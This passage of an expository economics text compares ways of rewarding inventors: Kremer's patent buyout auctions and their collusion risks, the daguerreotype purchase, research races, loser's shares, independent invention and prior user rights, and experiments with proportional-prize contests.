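Inventors also have reasons to accept a buyout that don't depend on the bids. After selling the patent, they can still make the product in competition with others, and they may profit if they have the lowest costs. An inventor who expects a markup of 2 also has more reason to improve and promote the product before selling the patent, because each extra dollar of patent value raises the buyout price by two dollars. This incentive largely disappears after the sale. A drug company, for example, has little reason to pay for tests of new uses for a medicine that anyone can make.

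### Bribing the bidders

Kremer saw collusion as perhaps the main weakness of the scheme. The inventor always receives a price based on the bids, but the highest bidder only occasionally has to pay. In the example, an inventor could bribe three companies to bid 160 each. The estimated value would rise to 200 and the government's offer to 400. The highest bidder would lose 60 if it had to buy the patent, but this happens only one time in ten, so its expected loss is 6. The inventor would gain 200 and could easily compensate the bidder.

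If the price is based on the third-highest bid, the inventor has to bribe three companies instead of one, and any of them might report the scheme. Kremer also proposed rewards for whistle-blowers and a ban on selling the patent back to the inventor. If a bid looked suspicious, the government could skip the random draw and make the bidder buy the patent at the price it had offered.

Another safeguard is a price cap, such as a multiple of the drug's yearly sales before the buyout. Companies might inflate the drug's sales, for example by giving hospitals discounts on other drugs. Kremer considered pharmaceuticals the best place to start, partly because many drugs are easy to manufacture and would attract plenty of bidders. In the 1990s, for instance, fourteen firms made one common asthma medicine. He suggested that a private foundation run the first trial.

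### Related patents

The random draw causes trouble when one patent affects the value of another. Patients can take one antidepressant, such as Prozac, instead of another, such as Zoloft. Suppose the Prozac patent is worth 100 if the Zoloft patent also has a private owner, but only 30 if anyone can make Zoloft. If the government will probably buy the Zoloft patent and has a 90 percent chance of placing it in the public domain, bidders will value the Prozac patent at only about 37. With a markup of 2, Prozac's inventor will get 74 instead of 200.

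Kremer's solution is a joint draw. If the first patent is still in private hands when the second comes up for auction, its owner can ask for the two to be auctioned together. A single draw then either places both in the public domain or sells each to its highest bidder. Since bidders pay only if both patents stay private, they don't need to account for competition from a product whose patent is in the public domain. Officials don't have to decide which drugs are substitutes, because pairing two unrelated patents does no harm.

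Complementary patents, which are worth more together than apart, create the opposite problem. Suppose two patents are worth 10 each on their own and 100 together. Once one is free to use, the other is worth 90. If bidders expect both to become free, each inventor can receive 180 at a markup of 2. The government would then pay 360 for a pair worth 200 to society. Inventors would also have a reason to split one invention into several patents. Kremer would therefore have the government buy complements as a set, with one price and one draw. If the owners could not agree to sell jointly, the government would offer to buy the patents of only one owner, chosen at random.

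### The daguerreotype purchase of 1839

Kremer's main historical example is the daguerreotype, the first widely used form of photography. In his account, Louis Daguerre could not find a private buyer for his process, and the French government bought the patent in 1839 and placed it in the public domain. Within months, publishers had translated Daguerre's instructions into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and chemistry.

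Historians have since corrected an important part of this account. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, reports that Daguerre never had a French patent, so France had bought a secret. In *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France*, the interior minister, Duchatel, argued that no patent could protect the process because anyone who learned it could use it. Without a purchase, he said, it might be lost when its inventors died.

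The price was not set by auction either. According to Duchatel, the inventors first asked for 2 million francs, a figure he justified by citing offers from foreign rulers. They settled for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Daguerre and 4,000 for the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce. Khan describes the purchase as rent-seeking, because Daguerre obtained the money by lobbying. François Arago, a scientist and politician, promoted his case in parliament and in the Academy of Sciences. On August 19, 1839, the public learned how the process worked at what the Metropolitan Museum of Art describes as a crowded joint session of two academies.

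Daguerre had a patent in England, so the process was not free there. He offered to sell the patent to the British government in March 1840, and the government declined the next day.

The English inventor William Fox Talbot had independently developed another process, which he patented in 1841. According to *New or Improved?*, a history of early American photographic patents, Talbot spent years pursuing people he accused of infringement, and his restrictions may have slowed the development of photography. Kremer drew a different warning from the same events, that a free technology can displace a better patented one. Later photographers did adopt Talbot's idea of printing from negatives.

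The French purchase of the daguerreotype process is reasonable evidence that open access helps an invention spread. It is weak evidence of how buyouts affect research, because Daguerre had finished the work before the government agreed to pay.

Kremer's other historical case shows the risk of trusting a government to pay. In 1802 Eli Whitney sold South Carolina the rights to his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, for $50,000. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed its decision in 1804. Kremer concluded that governments are more likely to underpay inventors than to waste money on useless patents, so he wanted bids to set the price and inventors to be free to refuse it.

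### What a buyout does to a race

If two firms compete to invent the medicine in the running example's fast race, they spend about 50 between them for a patent worth 100. A buyout at full social value raises the prize to 200 and their combined spending to about 100, while efficient spending is about 13.

The table also includes results for the slower race described earlier. The surplus is the medicine's expected value to society minus research spending. It ignores the cost of raising taxes and the occasional sale to a bidder.

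| Reward | Spending, fast race | Surplus, fast race | Spending, slow race | Surplus, slow race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent worth 100 | 50 | 97 | 45 | 59 |
| Buyout at 100 (no markup) | 50 | 146 | 45 | 93 |
| Buyout at 200 (markup of 2) | 100 | 98 | 97 | 69 |
| Efficient prize | 13 | 173 | 43 | 94 |

In the fast race, the buyout at 200 removes a deadweight loss of about 49, but the firms spend an extra 50 on research, so society gains almost nothing. The public pays the medicine's full value in taxes, and the whole surplus of 98 goes to the two firms.

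A buyout without a markup does much better in both races, because it ends monopoly pricing without making the race more intense. But inventors may refuse to sell if the bids are too low, as in the earlier example. Even a markup of 1.5 would raise spending in the fast race to about 75 and reduce the surplus to 122.

The efficient prize in the fast race is only about 26. A voluntary buyout cannot go that low, for the same reason that Shavell and van Ypersele's optional reward cannot: the inventor would keep the patent, which is worth 100. Kremer discussed an earlier proposal by Robert Guell and Marvin Fischbaum for the government to buy drug patents compulsorily at prices set by judges. He feared that this would let governments confiscate inventions. Paying the efficient price of 26 for a patent worth 100 would look like confiscation to the inventor.

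In the slow race, the efficient prize is about 96, so a buyout without a markup is close to ideal. A markup is justified when an inventor has no close rivals. A lone firm in the fast race would spend 9 to get a patent worth 100, but would spend 13, the efficient amount, to get a payment of 200. A markup can also make it worthwhile to do research that costs more than the patent would earn. The right markup therefore depends on how soon somebody else would have made the same invention, but Kremer's formula applies the same markup to all inventions.

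Kremer considered wasteful competition, but mainly the kind that begins after the first patent. Companies often develop "me-too" drugs, which resemble an existing drug and take some of its profits. A buyout removes this incentive because it leaves no monopoly profits to take. Kremer acknowledged that patent races could make one firm's research harmful to others, but argued from the available evidence that research usually helps other firms through spillovers more than it harms them. Part of that evidence was Cockburn and Henderson's work on drug companies, which cannot rule out that all of them steadily overspend. Even if spillovers are larger on average, a markup based on the average will overpay in close races.

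Racing also weakens Kremer's argument that limited collusion may do little harm because it mostly transfers money. If two firms in the fast race expected to inflate the price to 400, they would spend about 200 trying to win it, as much as the medicine is worth to society.

### Paying later inventors and foreign patients

Buyouts can also involve only private companies. Hopenhayn, Llobet and Mitchell (2006), in *Rewarding Sequential Innovators*, studied inventions that build on earlier ones. In their scheme, an inventor pays an upfront fee that sets a ceiling price at which the next innovator can buy the rights. A larger fee secures a higher ceiling. The next innovator must pay that price and then buy a similar contract of its own.

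*Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Llobet, Hopenhayn and Mitchell, 2000), the first version of the paper, explains that the scheme is designed for cases in which only the inventor knows how good an idea is. The inventor's choice of fee reveals the idea's quality, since a high ceiling is worth more to someone with a valuable idea. The scheme needs neither an auction nor a government purchase. James Watt blocked improvements to the steam engine, and the scheme prevents owners from doing this. But it transfers the exclusive rights to the next innovator instead of ending them, so customers may still pay monopoly prices.

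Public buyouts also face a problem when an invention sells abroad. Suppose half of the medicine's patients live outside the inventor's country. Under a patent, the inventor's country receives the full profit of 100, and its own patients gain another 25 beyond what they pay. Under a buyout, its patients would gain 100, and the payment to the inventor would only move money within the country. The country would be 25 worse off, although the world would gain 50.

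Ahmad, Naeher and Vollmer (2022), in *The international political economy of patent buyouts*, found that this loss of foreign profits can explain why countries avoid buyouts even when they know what patents are worth and can be trusted to pay. In their model, countries keep patents and subsidise prices at home, and only payments between governments can achieve the best outcome for the world. *The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts* adds the problem of elections. Buyouts are harder to achieve than patents because taxpayers may disagree about how much to spend on them and some countries may benefit without paying their share.

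### Nothing for the runner-up

A buyout pays only the inventor who holds the patent. A firm that would have made the same medicine a month later receives nothing. It may do worse than under an ordinary patent, where it could have earned a share of the market with a slightly different version. After a buyout, that version has to compete with a product selling at cost, and bidders will pay only for its advantages over that product. This discourages imitation, but it also lowers the reward for finishing second, which adds to the gap created by the buyout's markup for the winner.

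van Hout, McHardy and Tsuchiya analyse a policy under which society buys the patent on the first drug in a new class and grants no patents on later drugs in that class. This would reduce spending on near-copies, but two companies already developing similar drugs would have even more reason to race.

Exclusive rights are also difficult to divide between competing inventors. Hopenhayn and Mitchell (2011), in *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators*, modelled two firms whose inventions build on one another and compete. A planner who cannot observe the quality of the inventions must reward the firms with rights to sell their products, and rights promised to one firm reduce the value of the other's. The best policy in their model eventually promises nearly everything to one firm. A government that pays in cash avoids this problem because it can divide the payment between the winner and a close rival.

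## Paying the runner-up: shared patents and loser's shares

A second prize gives firms less reason to race, because the firm that finishes second still gets something. If the second prize is too large, however, each firm would rather let its rival pay for the research. Some combinations of first and second prizes avoid both problems and make both firms work at the efficient pace. A sponsor can pay these prizes in cash, and patent law can do something similar by letting a second inventor use or sell the invention.

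### From racing to waiting

Doraszelski calculated how the loser's payoff changes a race between two identical firms. As in Lee and Wilde's model, each firm pays running costs until one succeeds. A firm's effort, u, is also its yearly hazard rate and costs u²/2 a year. The interest rate is 5 percent, and the winner's patent is worth 0.23 in the model's units. The table compares a race in which the loser gets nothing with one in which the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free. Efficient effort is the effort that maximises the two firms' joint profit.

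| | Winner receives | Loser receives | Effort of each firm | Efficient effort | Joint profit | Highest possible joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.23 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 0.128 | 0.146 |
| Costless imitation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.129 | 0.316 | 0.333 |

In the winner-take-all race, each firm works about twice as hard as is efficient, the expected wait is three years instead of nearly six, and the firms lose about 12 percent of the possible joint profit. With costless imitation, each firm works at little more than half the efficient pace, the expected wait is nearly seven years instead of about four, and the firms lose about 5 percent of the possible joint profit.

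The difference depends on whether a firm gains or loses when its rival succeeds. In the winner-take-all race, a firm that is still competing can expect a profit of 0.064, which it loses if its rival wins, so it works harder when its rival does. Doraszelski calls this a pre-emption game. With costless imitation, a firm that is still competing can expect about 0.158, and it will receive 0.23 as soon as either firm succeeds. It can therefore work less when its rival works harder, which makes the race a waiting game.

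Doraszelski proved that two competing firms do too much research if losing the race leaves a firm worse off than still being in it, and too little if losing leaves it better off. This holds when the discovery is worth as much to society as the two firms' combined payoffs. If the loser receives something but less than the winner, firms have both a reason to hurry and a reason to wait.

### Splitting 100 between two firms

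The running example can show how large the loser's share, L, should be. Let W be the winner's payment. In Loury's model, where h(x) is a firm's own hazard rate and a is its rival's, the firm's expected profit becomes

(W h(x) + L a) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

The firm raises its spending until

h′(x) [W(a + r) − L a] / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

Comparing this with the condition for efficient spending on a discovery worth V gives

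W(a + r) − L a = V r

or, dividing by a + r,

W = V r/(a + r) + L a/(a + r)

The first term is the value of the lead, which is also the efficient prize when the loser gets nothing. The second term is the present value of the payment the firm could have expected as the loser. A firm that wins gives up this payment, so the winner's payment has to make up for it.

In the fast race, V is 100, r is 0.05 and each firm's efficient hazard rate is 0.225. Multiplying the condition by 20 gives 5.5W − 4.5L = 100. If the two payments must add up to 100, the winner should get 55 and the loser 45. The table shows the results of other splits.

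| Winner | Loser | Total spending | Expected wait | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 4.8 months | 48 |
| 75 | 25 | 26 | 9 months | 70 |
| 55 | 45 | 9 | 2.2 years | 81 |
| 50 | 50 | 6 | 3.3 years | 80 |

An equal split leads to too little research, but the loss is only about 1, compared with 33 under winner-take-all. Even a rough sharing rule is a large improvement when research is this productive.

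Sharing is riskier when research is slow. In the slower race described earlier, the efficient split is about 72 for the winner and 28 for the loser. An equal split cuts total spending to 12, below the efficient level of 25. The surplus is then 25, about the same as under winner-take-all. If the discovery is worth 300 to society but the firms can share only 100, they do too little research even under winner-take-all, and an equal split reduces the surplus from about 163 to 99.

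### The size of the payments

Efficiency fixes the relation between the two payments but not how large they are. Every pair of payments in this table leads two firms to spend the efficient 9 in the fast race, for a surplus of 81:

| Winner | Loser | Expected cost to the sponsor | Firms' joint profit | Gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | 0 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 73.6 |
| 38.5 | 24.9 | 57 | 48 | 33 |
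| 55 | 45 | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 171 | −90 |

In the second row, the firms expect the same profit as from racing for 100. With this arrangement, unlike a small prize for the winner alone, a sponsor could replace the race without making the firms worse off, and the public would gain 33.

Doraszelski found that the planner can also choose among many efficient pairs of payments in the model with running costs. For a discovery worth 0.23 to society, the efficient payments to the winner (W) and the loser (L) satisfy W = 0.1122 + 0.6304L. Each firm's expected profit ranges from 0.027 to 0.146 along this line, compared with 0.064 in the winner-take-all race. Doraszelski also proved that a planner can always induce efficient effort with payments that total less than the discovery is worth.

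The size of the payments still matters if anyone can enter. Suppose n firms share the 100 in the running example. The efficient rule gives the winner a bonus of 10 and divides the other 90 equally among all the firms, including the winner. With five firms, the winner receives 28 and each loser 18. Total research spending stays at 9, but each firm has a good chance of being paid for losing. If entry requires a laboratory costing 3.9, twenty firms will enter and spend 78 on laboratories, which uses up almost the whole surplus. A generous loser's share therefore requires a limit on who can claim it.

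### Compensating losers for the end of the race

The 55/45 split follows a general principle that the economist Dale Mortensen analysed in 1982 in *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games*. The winner should receive the full value of the discovery and compensate the losers for their lost chance of winning. In the running example, each firm can expect winnings of 45 while the race is on, leaving aside what it has already spent. If its rival wins, it receives 45 and is no worse off. Neither firm can gain or lose at the other's expense, so each has the right incentive to work.

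Doraszelski's figures also fit this principle. If the payments add up to the value of the discovery, the efficient payments are 0.158 for the winner and 0.073 for the loser. The loser's payment equals each firm's expected profit while it is still in the race. The winner receives about 68 percent of the total, compared with 55 percent in the running example. Discovery takes longer in Doraszelski's race, so the chance of winning later is worth less and the loser needs less compensation.

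Calculating this compensation could be difficult, because it depends on how likely the loser was to win and how soon. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Wu (2024) found a simpler rule for research projects that may turn out to be impossible. In Wu's model, several researchers give up ordinary income to work on an idea. The longer they go without success, the more they doubt it will work. They must decide when to quit.

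Suppose a month of work costs a firm 4 in lost income. If the idea is sound, the month has a 10 percent chance of producing a breakthrough that makes two firms better off by 100 in total. Another month is worth its cost as long as there is at least a 40 percent chance that the idea is sound, because 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4. What each firm does depends on how a breakthrough affects the loser:

- If the loser gains 20, the winner gains only 80, and each firm quits when the chance falls below 50 percent.
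- If the loser neither gains nor loses, the winner gains 100, and both firms quit at the efficient 40 percent.
- If the loser is worse off by 20, the winner gains 120, and the firms continue at least until the chance falls to 33 percent.

Wu proved that the outcome is efficient only in the middle case, when losing leaves a firm exactly as well off as its ordinary business would have. A loser whose business suffers from the breakthrough therefore needs compensation for exactly that loss. This is consistent with Mortensen's principle, because a firm about to quit values staying in the race no more than its ordinary business. Winner-take-all and equal sharing are both inefficient in Wu's model.

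The rule requires only that a contract can identify the winner, so nobody has to observe how hard the others worked. If it is unclear who won, paying researchers according to their effort at the moment of the breakthrough also works. But the rule can fail if some researchers are more productive than others, because they should then quit at different times. Wu counts only the researchers' gains, so the rule also does not correct for benefits to customers.

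Making firms share information may not substitute for sharing the reward. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that have separate evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. If the firms are equally well placed and the winner takes all, they dissipate the entire rent no matter how much of their evidence becomes public.

### Independent invention as a defence

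A court can share the reward without paying anyone by letting a firm that made the invention independently sell it, even though a rival has the patent. Trade-secret law and copyright already allow independent creation, but patent law generally lets the holder stop an independent inventor.

Maurer and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Independent Invention Defence in Intellectual Property*, argued that the patent rule is worse in any industry where inventing something a second time costs nearly as much as inventing it the first time. Their argument applies to races and to inventions that only one firm has pursued.

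The medicine from the earlier sections, which earns a patent holder 100, can illustrate the effect on a race. If several firms sell it and choose their output independently, each firm earns 44 when there are two, 25 when there are three and 16 when there are four. Suppose each firm must spend 20 on research and is then certain to succeed.

| Who may sell | Firms that enter | Research spending | Firms' joint profit | Patients' gain | Total surplus |
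|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patent holder | 5 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Every independent inventor | 3 | 60 | 15 | 112.5 | 127.5 |

Competition after the race lowers the price, which helps patients and makes entering the race less attractive. Two of the three firms' research programmes still duplicate the third. In their 1998 working paper, Maurer and Scotchmer noted that a fixed group of firms could avoid this duplication by forming a joint venture, but not if another firm is always ready to compete with it.

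The second part of the argument concerns a firm that already has a patent. If others may invent the medicine again at a cost of 20, the holder cannot keep charging the monopoly price, because a newcomer could enter and earn 44. The holder's best response is to license the medicine to two other firms at a low royalty, which commits it to a price too low for another entrant to cover its research costs. The threat of entry therefore lowers the markup over production cost from 10 to about 5.6 per unit without anyone repeating the research. Patients' gain rises from 50 to 104, and the patent holder still earns about 81, well above its research cost of 20.

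The argument fails if duplication is cheap. If a rival could reproduce the medicine for 5, the patent holder would have to license it so widely that the holder's profit would fall to about 44, and a medicine that cost 60 to develop would never be made. The defence must therefore exclude copying. Maurer and Scotchmer pointed to the "clean rooms" that software companies use, where monitored engineers work without access to a rival's design. Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, would limit the defence to people who made the invention before they had notice that someone else had already made it.

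### Permissive and runner-up patents

Another approach is to give more than one firm a patent. de Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989), in *The case for permissive patents*, argued that patent law could and should allow multiple prizes. They found that even abolishing patents might be an improvement in some cases, because it would raise the returns to firms that finish late. A patent office could award several patents by keeping applications secret for a period and granting a patent to every firm that applies for the same invention before the period ends.

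Henry (2010), in *Runner-up Patents*, studied the length of this period. Under the scheme, a later inventor can share the patent by making the discovery within a set time of the first. Policymakers can then adjust this time limit as well as the patent's length and breadth. In the working-paper version, Henry accepts that sharing may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the benefits of competition between the patent holders outweigh this under very general conditions.

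A time limit is useful because it reduces the reward most when firms race hardest. Suppose the limit is one year and both firms in the running example carry on with the research they have paid for. The loser has a 20 percent chance of finishing in time to share the patent if the firms are working at the efficient pace, and a 71 percent chance if they have spent as much as they would in a winner-take-all race for 100.

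### Prior user rights

A prior user right lets a firm continue to use an invention that someone else has patented. Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, treated inventions made at nearly the same time as simultaneous. If both firms succeed, one gets the patent and the other may still use the invention. Shapiro found that the right has advantages even when firms are not overspending on research.

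The first result depends on the ratio of deadweight loss to profit. With one seller, the medicine earns a profit of 100 and causes a deadweight loss of 50, a ratio of 0.5. With two sellers, the joint profit is 89 and the deadweight loss is 22, a ratio of about 0.25, so the same reward for research causes less deadweight loss. Shapiro showed that prior user rights are worthwhile whenever this ratio is lower with two sellers than with one, provided that lawmakers also set the best patent term. They can lengthen the term to make up for some of the lost profit.

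Prior user rights can also lead rivals to try different approaches. In the earlier example, neither firm wanted to switch from a standard method with a 50 percent chance of success to an unusual one with a 30 percent chance. Suppose instead that when both succeed, competition leaves each with 40. If both use the standard method, each expects to earn 20. A firm that switches expects 21, because it is less likely to share the market. Switching now benefits the firm as well as society. For the same reason, prior user rights encourage firms to work on larger, harder markets where their rivals are less likely to succeed.

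This effect can go too far if competition between two sellers would push the price down to production cost. Being the second inventor is then worth nothing, and firms may choose approaches that are too unlikely to work. Even so, Shapiro found that some degree of prior user rights, such as rights that apply only in some cases, is always beneficial in these models.

The United States has had a general prior user right since 2011, but it is narrow. Lemley (2024), in *Where Are All the Prior Users in Patent Cases?*, found that courts had considered the substance of the defence in only four cases by September 2024. Only one court applied it, as part of its reason for refusing a preliminary injunction. An American government study had counted 90 cases in Japan that reached judgment.

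Lemley attributes the difference mainly to the limits of the American right. A firm must have used the invention commercially for more than a year before the patent application. It cannot sell the right separately or extend it to a new site, and the right covers only processes and products used in a commercial process. Many other countries protect any use that began before the application. Germany and Japan also protect firms that were only preparing to use the invention. Lemley recommends that the United States adopt similarly broad rules.

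The American prior-user right does almost nothing for the losers of close races. A firm gets no protection if it began using an invention only a month before its rival applied for a patent, or if it finished a month afterwards. The small number of cases therefore doesn't show how firms would behave if they expected to share the reward.

Shapiro considered secrecy the main drawback of prior user rights, because a firm that can safely keep using its invention has less reason to publish it in a patent. Current rules strongly encourage patenting. IPWatchdog reports that firms in fields with frequent races file 53 percent more patents and tend to patent smaller steps. Lemley doubts that a stronger prior user defence would lead many firms to choose secrecy, because patents protect most inventions much better.

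Gabrovski (2017), in *The Patent System as a Tool for Eroding Market Power*, shows that firms may continue to patent even when prior users keep their rights, because a patent can still block rivals that invented at nearly the same time without patenting. The best policy in the model can be weak protection that leads some firms to patent and others to keep identical inventions secret. However, the model leaves out how such protection affects the incentive to invent.

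### The case for a single winner

Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, disputed these proposals. They argued that letting later inventors share the market can turn a race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. In a model that includes both effects, they found winner-take-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

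The medicine example shows how much the first objection depends on the speed of research. Suppose two firms may both sell the medicine as soon as either succeeds, so each earns 44.

| Who may sell | Spending, fast race | Surplus, fast race | Spending, slow race | Surplus, slow race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 50 | 97 | 45 | 59 |
| Both firms | 6 | 145 | 10 | 49 |

In the fast race, sharing saves so much research money that it is clearly better, even though the expected wait rises from about five months to three and a half years. In the slow race, sharing raises the expected wait from about nine years to 41, and the lower price does not make up for the delay. A sponsor's efficient prize would do better than either patent rule in both races.

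These figures assume that the loser can sell the medicine without finishing its own research, which is the assumption most favourable to waiting. In Shapiro's model, a firm earns nothing unless its own project succeeds, so it cannot rely on its rival. Maurer and Scotchmer's model leaves out the date of discovery, and they acknowledged that their proposal could slow innovation if larger rewards lead to earlier discoveries.

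Franzoni and Denicolò (2011), in *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently: The Case for Exclusive Rights*, made a related objection to comparing only profit and deadweight loss. They called the loser's profit a "consolation prize" that weakens the incentive to win. In the fast race, a joint profit of 89 leads two firms to spend about 44 on research if the winner receives all of it, but only 6 if they divide it equally.

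Requiring the loser to finish reduces the incentive to wait, but it leads to the duplication that Denicolò and Franzoni warned about. Suppose one firm has just invented the medicine and its rival needs to spend another 30 to complete its own version. The rival will, because it can then earn 44. But a second seller reduces the deadweight loss by only 28, so society loses 2. The rival's profit comes partly from the winner, whose profit falls by 56.

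Maurer and Scotchmer reply that the winner would offer a licence before the rival spent the money. The rival would accept any deal worth more than the 14 it could earn by finishing, and nobody would waste the 30. Whether sharing causes duplication therefore depends partly on how easily the firms can find each other and agree on terms. It also depends on how much of the research remains, since sharing can't cause further duplication if both firms have already finished.

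*Rewarding innovation efficiently: Research spill-overs and exclusive IP rights* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2011) identifies three conditions that favour a single winner: weak competition from potential imitators, large research investments and small research spillovers. Weak competition matters because the price then falls little when a second firm enters, so customers gain little from a shared patent.

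The number of potential rivals also affects the licensing argument. Ottoz and Cugno point out in *The independent invention defence in a Cournot duopoly model* that Maurer and Scotchmer assumed an unlimited supply of firms that might repeat the invention. Under that assumption, the winner has to keep its price low to discourage the next firm. If only one other firm could make the medicine, the winner could license that firm on terms that keep the price high, and the two could share most of the monopoly profit.

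## Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to performance

The loser's shares discussed so far are fixed payments, so a losing firm receives the same amount whether it had almost finished or barely started. A proportional prize divides a fixed sum among all contestants according to each one's share of total performance. Payoffs are more equal than under winner-take-all, but contestants don't necessarily spend less.

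### The same expected reward as a lottery

Suppose a firm's performance is proportional to its spending, x, and all firms together spend X. In Tullock's lottery contest, the firm wins the prize, V, with probability x/X. Under a proportional prize, it receives V x/X for certain. Its expected profit is V x/X − x in both cases, so a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about expected profit, spends the same under either rule.

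The fast race in the running example is close to such a lottery, and two firms competing for 100 spend about 25 each. They would spend about the same if a sponsor divided the 100 in proportion to performance. Each would then make a profit of about 25, whereas in the lottery the winner gains about 75 and the loser loses about 25.

The equal split described earlier also pays each firm 50, but total spending is only about 6 because neither firm can increase its share by spending more. Under a proportional prize, a firm that raises its spending from 25 to 26 receives about 51 instead of 50, and the whole gain is business stealing because its rival's payment falls to about 49.

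To reduce spending, the sponsor has to offer less money or make the shares less sensitive to performance. A proportional prize of 18 would lead the two firms to spend 9 in total, the efficient amount. If the sponsor kept the prize at 100 but divided it in proportion to the square root of performance, a firm that did four times as well as its rival would receive only twice as much. Total spending would fall from 50 to 25.

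The sponsor also has to measure how much each contestant achieved, not just who came first. This is easier for crop yields or production costs than for a discovery that a firm either makes or doesn't make.

### Spending in laboratory contests

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) tested these predictions with 144 students at Purdue University. In each round, two students competed for a prize of 100. An effort of e cost e²/100, and a computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to determine performance. Every student played 20 rounds under each of three rules: the best performer won the prize, a lottery gave each student a chance of winning equal to their share of total performance, or the students divided the prize in proportion to performance.

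In half the sessions, the random number was between 0.5 and 1.5. In the other half, it was between 0 and 2, so luck mattered more. The table shows how much of the prize the two students used up, calculated from their average payoffs.

| Rule | Less luck: predicted | Less luck: actual | More luck: predicted | More luck: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | 100% | 87% | 50% | 58% |
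| Lottery | 24% | 61% | 19% | 48% |
| Proportional prize | 24% | 46% | 19% | 42% |

When luck mattered less, replacing a prize for the best performer with a proportional prize cut dissipation by 41 percentage points. About 26 of those points came from first changing the contest to a lottery, which made the outcome less sensitive to performance, and only 15 from then sharing the prize. A proportional prize can therefore save a lot of money if the best performer would otherwise be certain to win, but it saves less if the race already works like a lottery.

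Sharing the prize still had an effect that the theory did not predict. The enjoyment of winning may explain part of it, since a shared prize has no clear winner. Students who spent more on a contest with no prize money also tended to put more effort into the contests with prizes, and this relationship was about twice as strong in the lottery as in the proportional contest.

The cost of effort also affects how well sharing works. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, compared lotteries and proportional prizes under two cost rules. Groups of four students competed for a prize of 80 over 30 rounds. Under the first rule, each unit of effort cost 1, and under the second, an effort of e cost e²/30, so each additional unit cost more than the last. The theory predicts an effort of 15 under either prize and either cost rule.

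| Rule | Cost of effort | Average effort | Average spending by the group | Predicted spending by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Constant | 26.2 | 105 | 60 |
| Proportional prize | Constant | 23.0 | 92 | 60 |
| Lottery | Rising | 29.0 | 158 | 30 |
| Proportional prize | Rising | 17.7 | 52 | 30 |

With constant costs, sharing the prize reduced effort, but not by a statistically significant amount. With rising costs, it reduced the group's spending by two-thirds. Rising costs did not help in the lottery because they made low effort cheaper as well as high effort more expensive. Under constant costs, 8 of the 36 lottery players usually stayed out or spent almost nothing in the later rounds. Under rising costs, most players chose an effort between 20 and 30.

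Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell whether sharing worked by removing the thrill of winning, reducing risk or helping players learn from their earnings. In three of the four versions, including the proportional prize with constant costs, the average group spent more than the prize was worth. Sharing therefore does not reliably limit spending if the prize is too large.

### Who enters and what they try

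In both of these experiments, everyone had to compete. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let 69 students choose whether to enter. The students added sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes, and could either take 40 cents for each correct answer or join a four-person contest for $20. Their opponents were earlier participants whose scores the researchers had recorded, and each student saw how well those opponents had done when paid per answer.

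Each student had three chances to enter a winner-take-all contest and three to enter a proportional one, which made 207 decisions of each kind. Students entered the proportional contest 129 times and the winner-take-all contest 85 times. The difference was largest when one of the opponents was exceptionally good:

| Opponents | Entered winner-take-all | Entered proportional |
|---|---|---|
| A group with one "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
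| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |

Students who entered proportional contests solved 1,509 problems, 40 percent more than the 1,077 solved in winner-take-all contests. This was almost entirely because more students entered, since a given student did about equally well under either rule. The proportional prize mostly shifted work into the contest from students who would otherwise have chosen to be paid per answer. When the problems solved for per-answer pay are included, the totals were 2,580 with the proportional contest and 2,517 with the winner-take-all contest, a difference of 2.5 percent.

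A sponsor that wants to draw researchers into a neglected field may consider this a success, but in a patent race that already has too many firms, attracting weaker ones would add to the waste.

Sharing a prize can also affect how adventurous the work is. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a 54-hour software contest with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific. The 184 participants, working alone or in teams, had to design software to help small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access medical equipment. The researchers randomly assigned entrants to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes totaling the same amount, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth place. The judges did not know which prize structure applied to each entry, according to NBER Digest's *The Size of the Prize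 Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020).

Under each arrangement, about a third of entrants submitted a project. Judges ranked the single-prize projects almost 25 percent higher for novelty, but found no significant difference in overall quality or in any of the other four categories. The evidence is limited because the judges scored only 42 projects. The ten prizes also had fixed values, so the experiment tested spreading money across ranks, not a proportional prize.

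A hypothetical example shows why a proportional prize might have a similar effect. Three contestants compete for 100, and two of them will each produce a result of 10. The third can also produce 10, or can try an unusual approach that is equally likely to produce 20 or nothing. If the best result takes the whole prize and ties are broken at random, the third contestant's expected winnings are 33 with the safe approach and 50 with the unusual one. Under a proportional prize, the safe approach still brings 33, but the unusual one brings an average of only 25, because it earns 50 if it works (20 out of a total of 40) and nothing if it fails.

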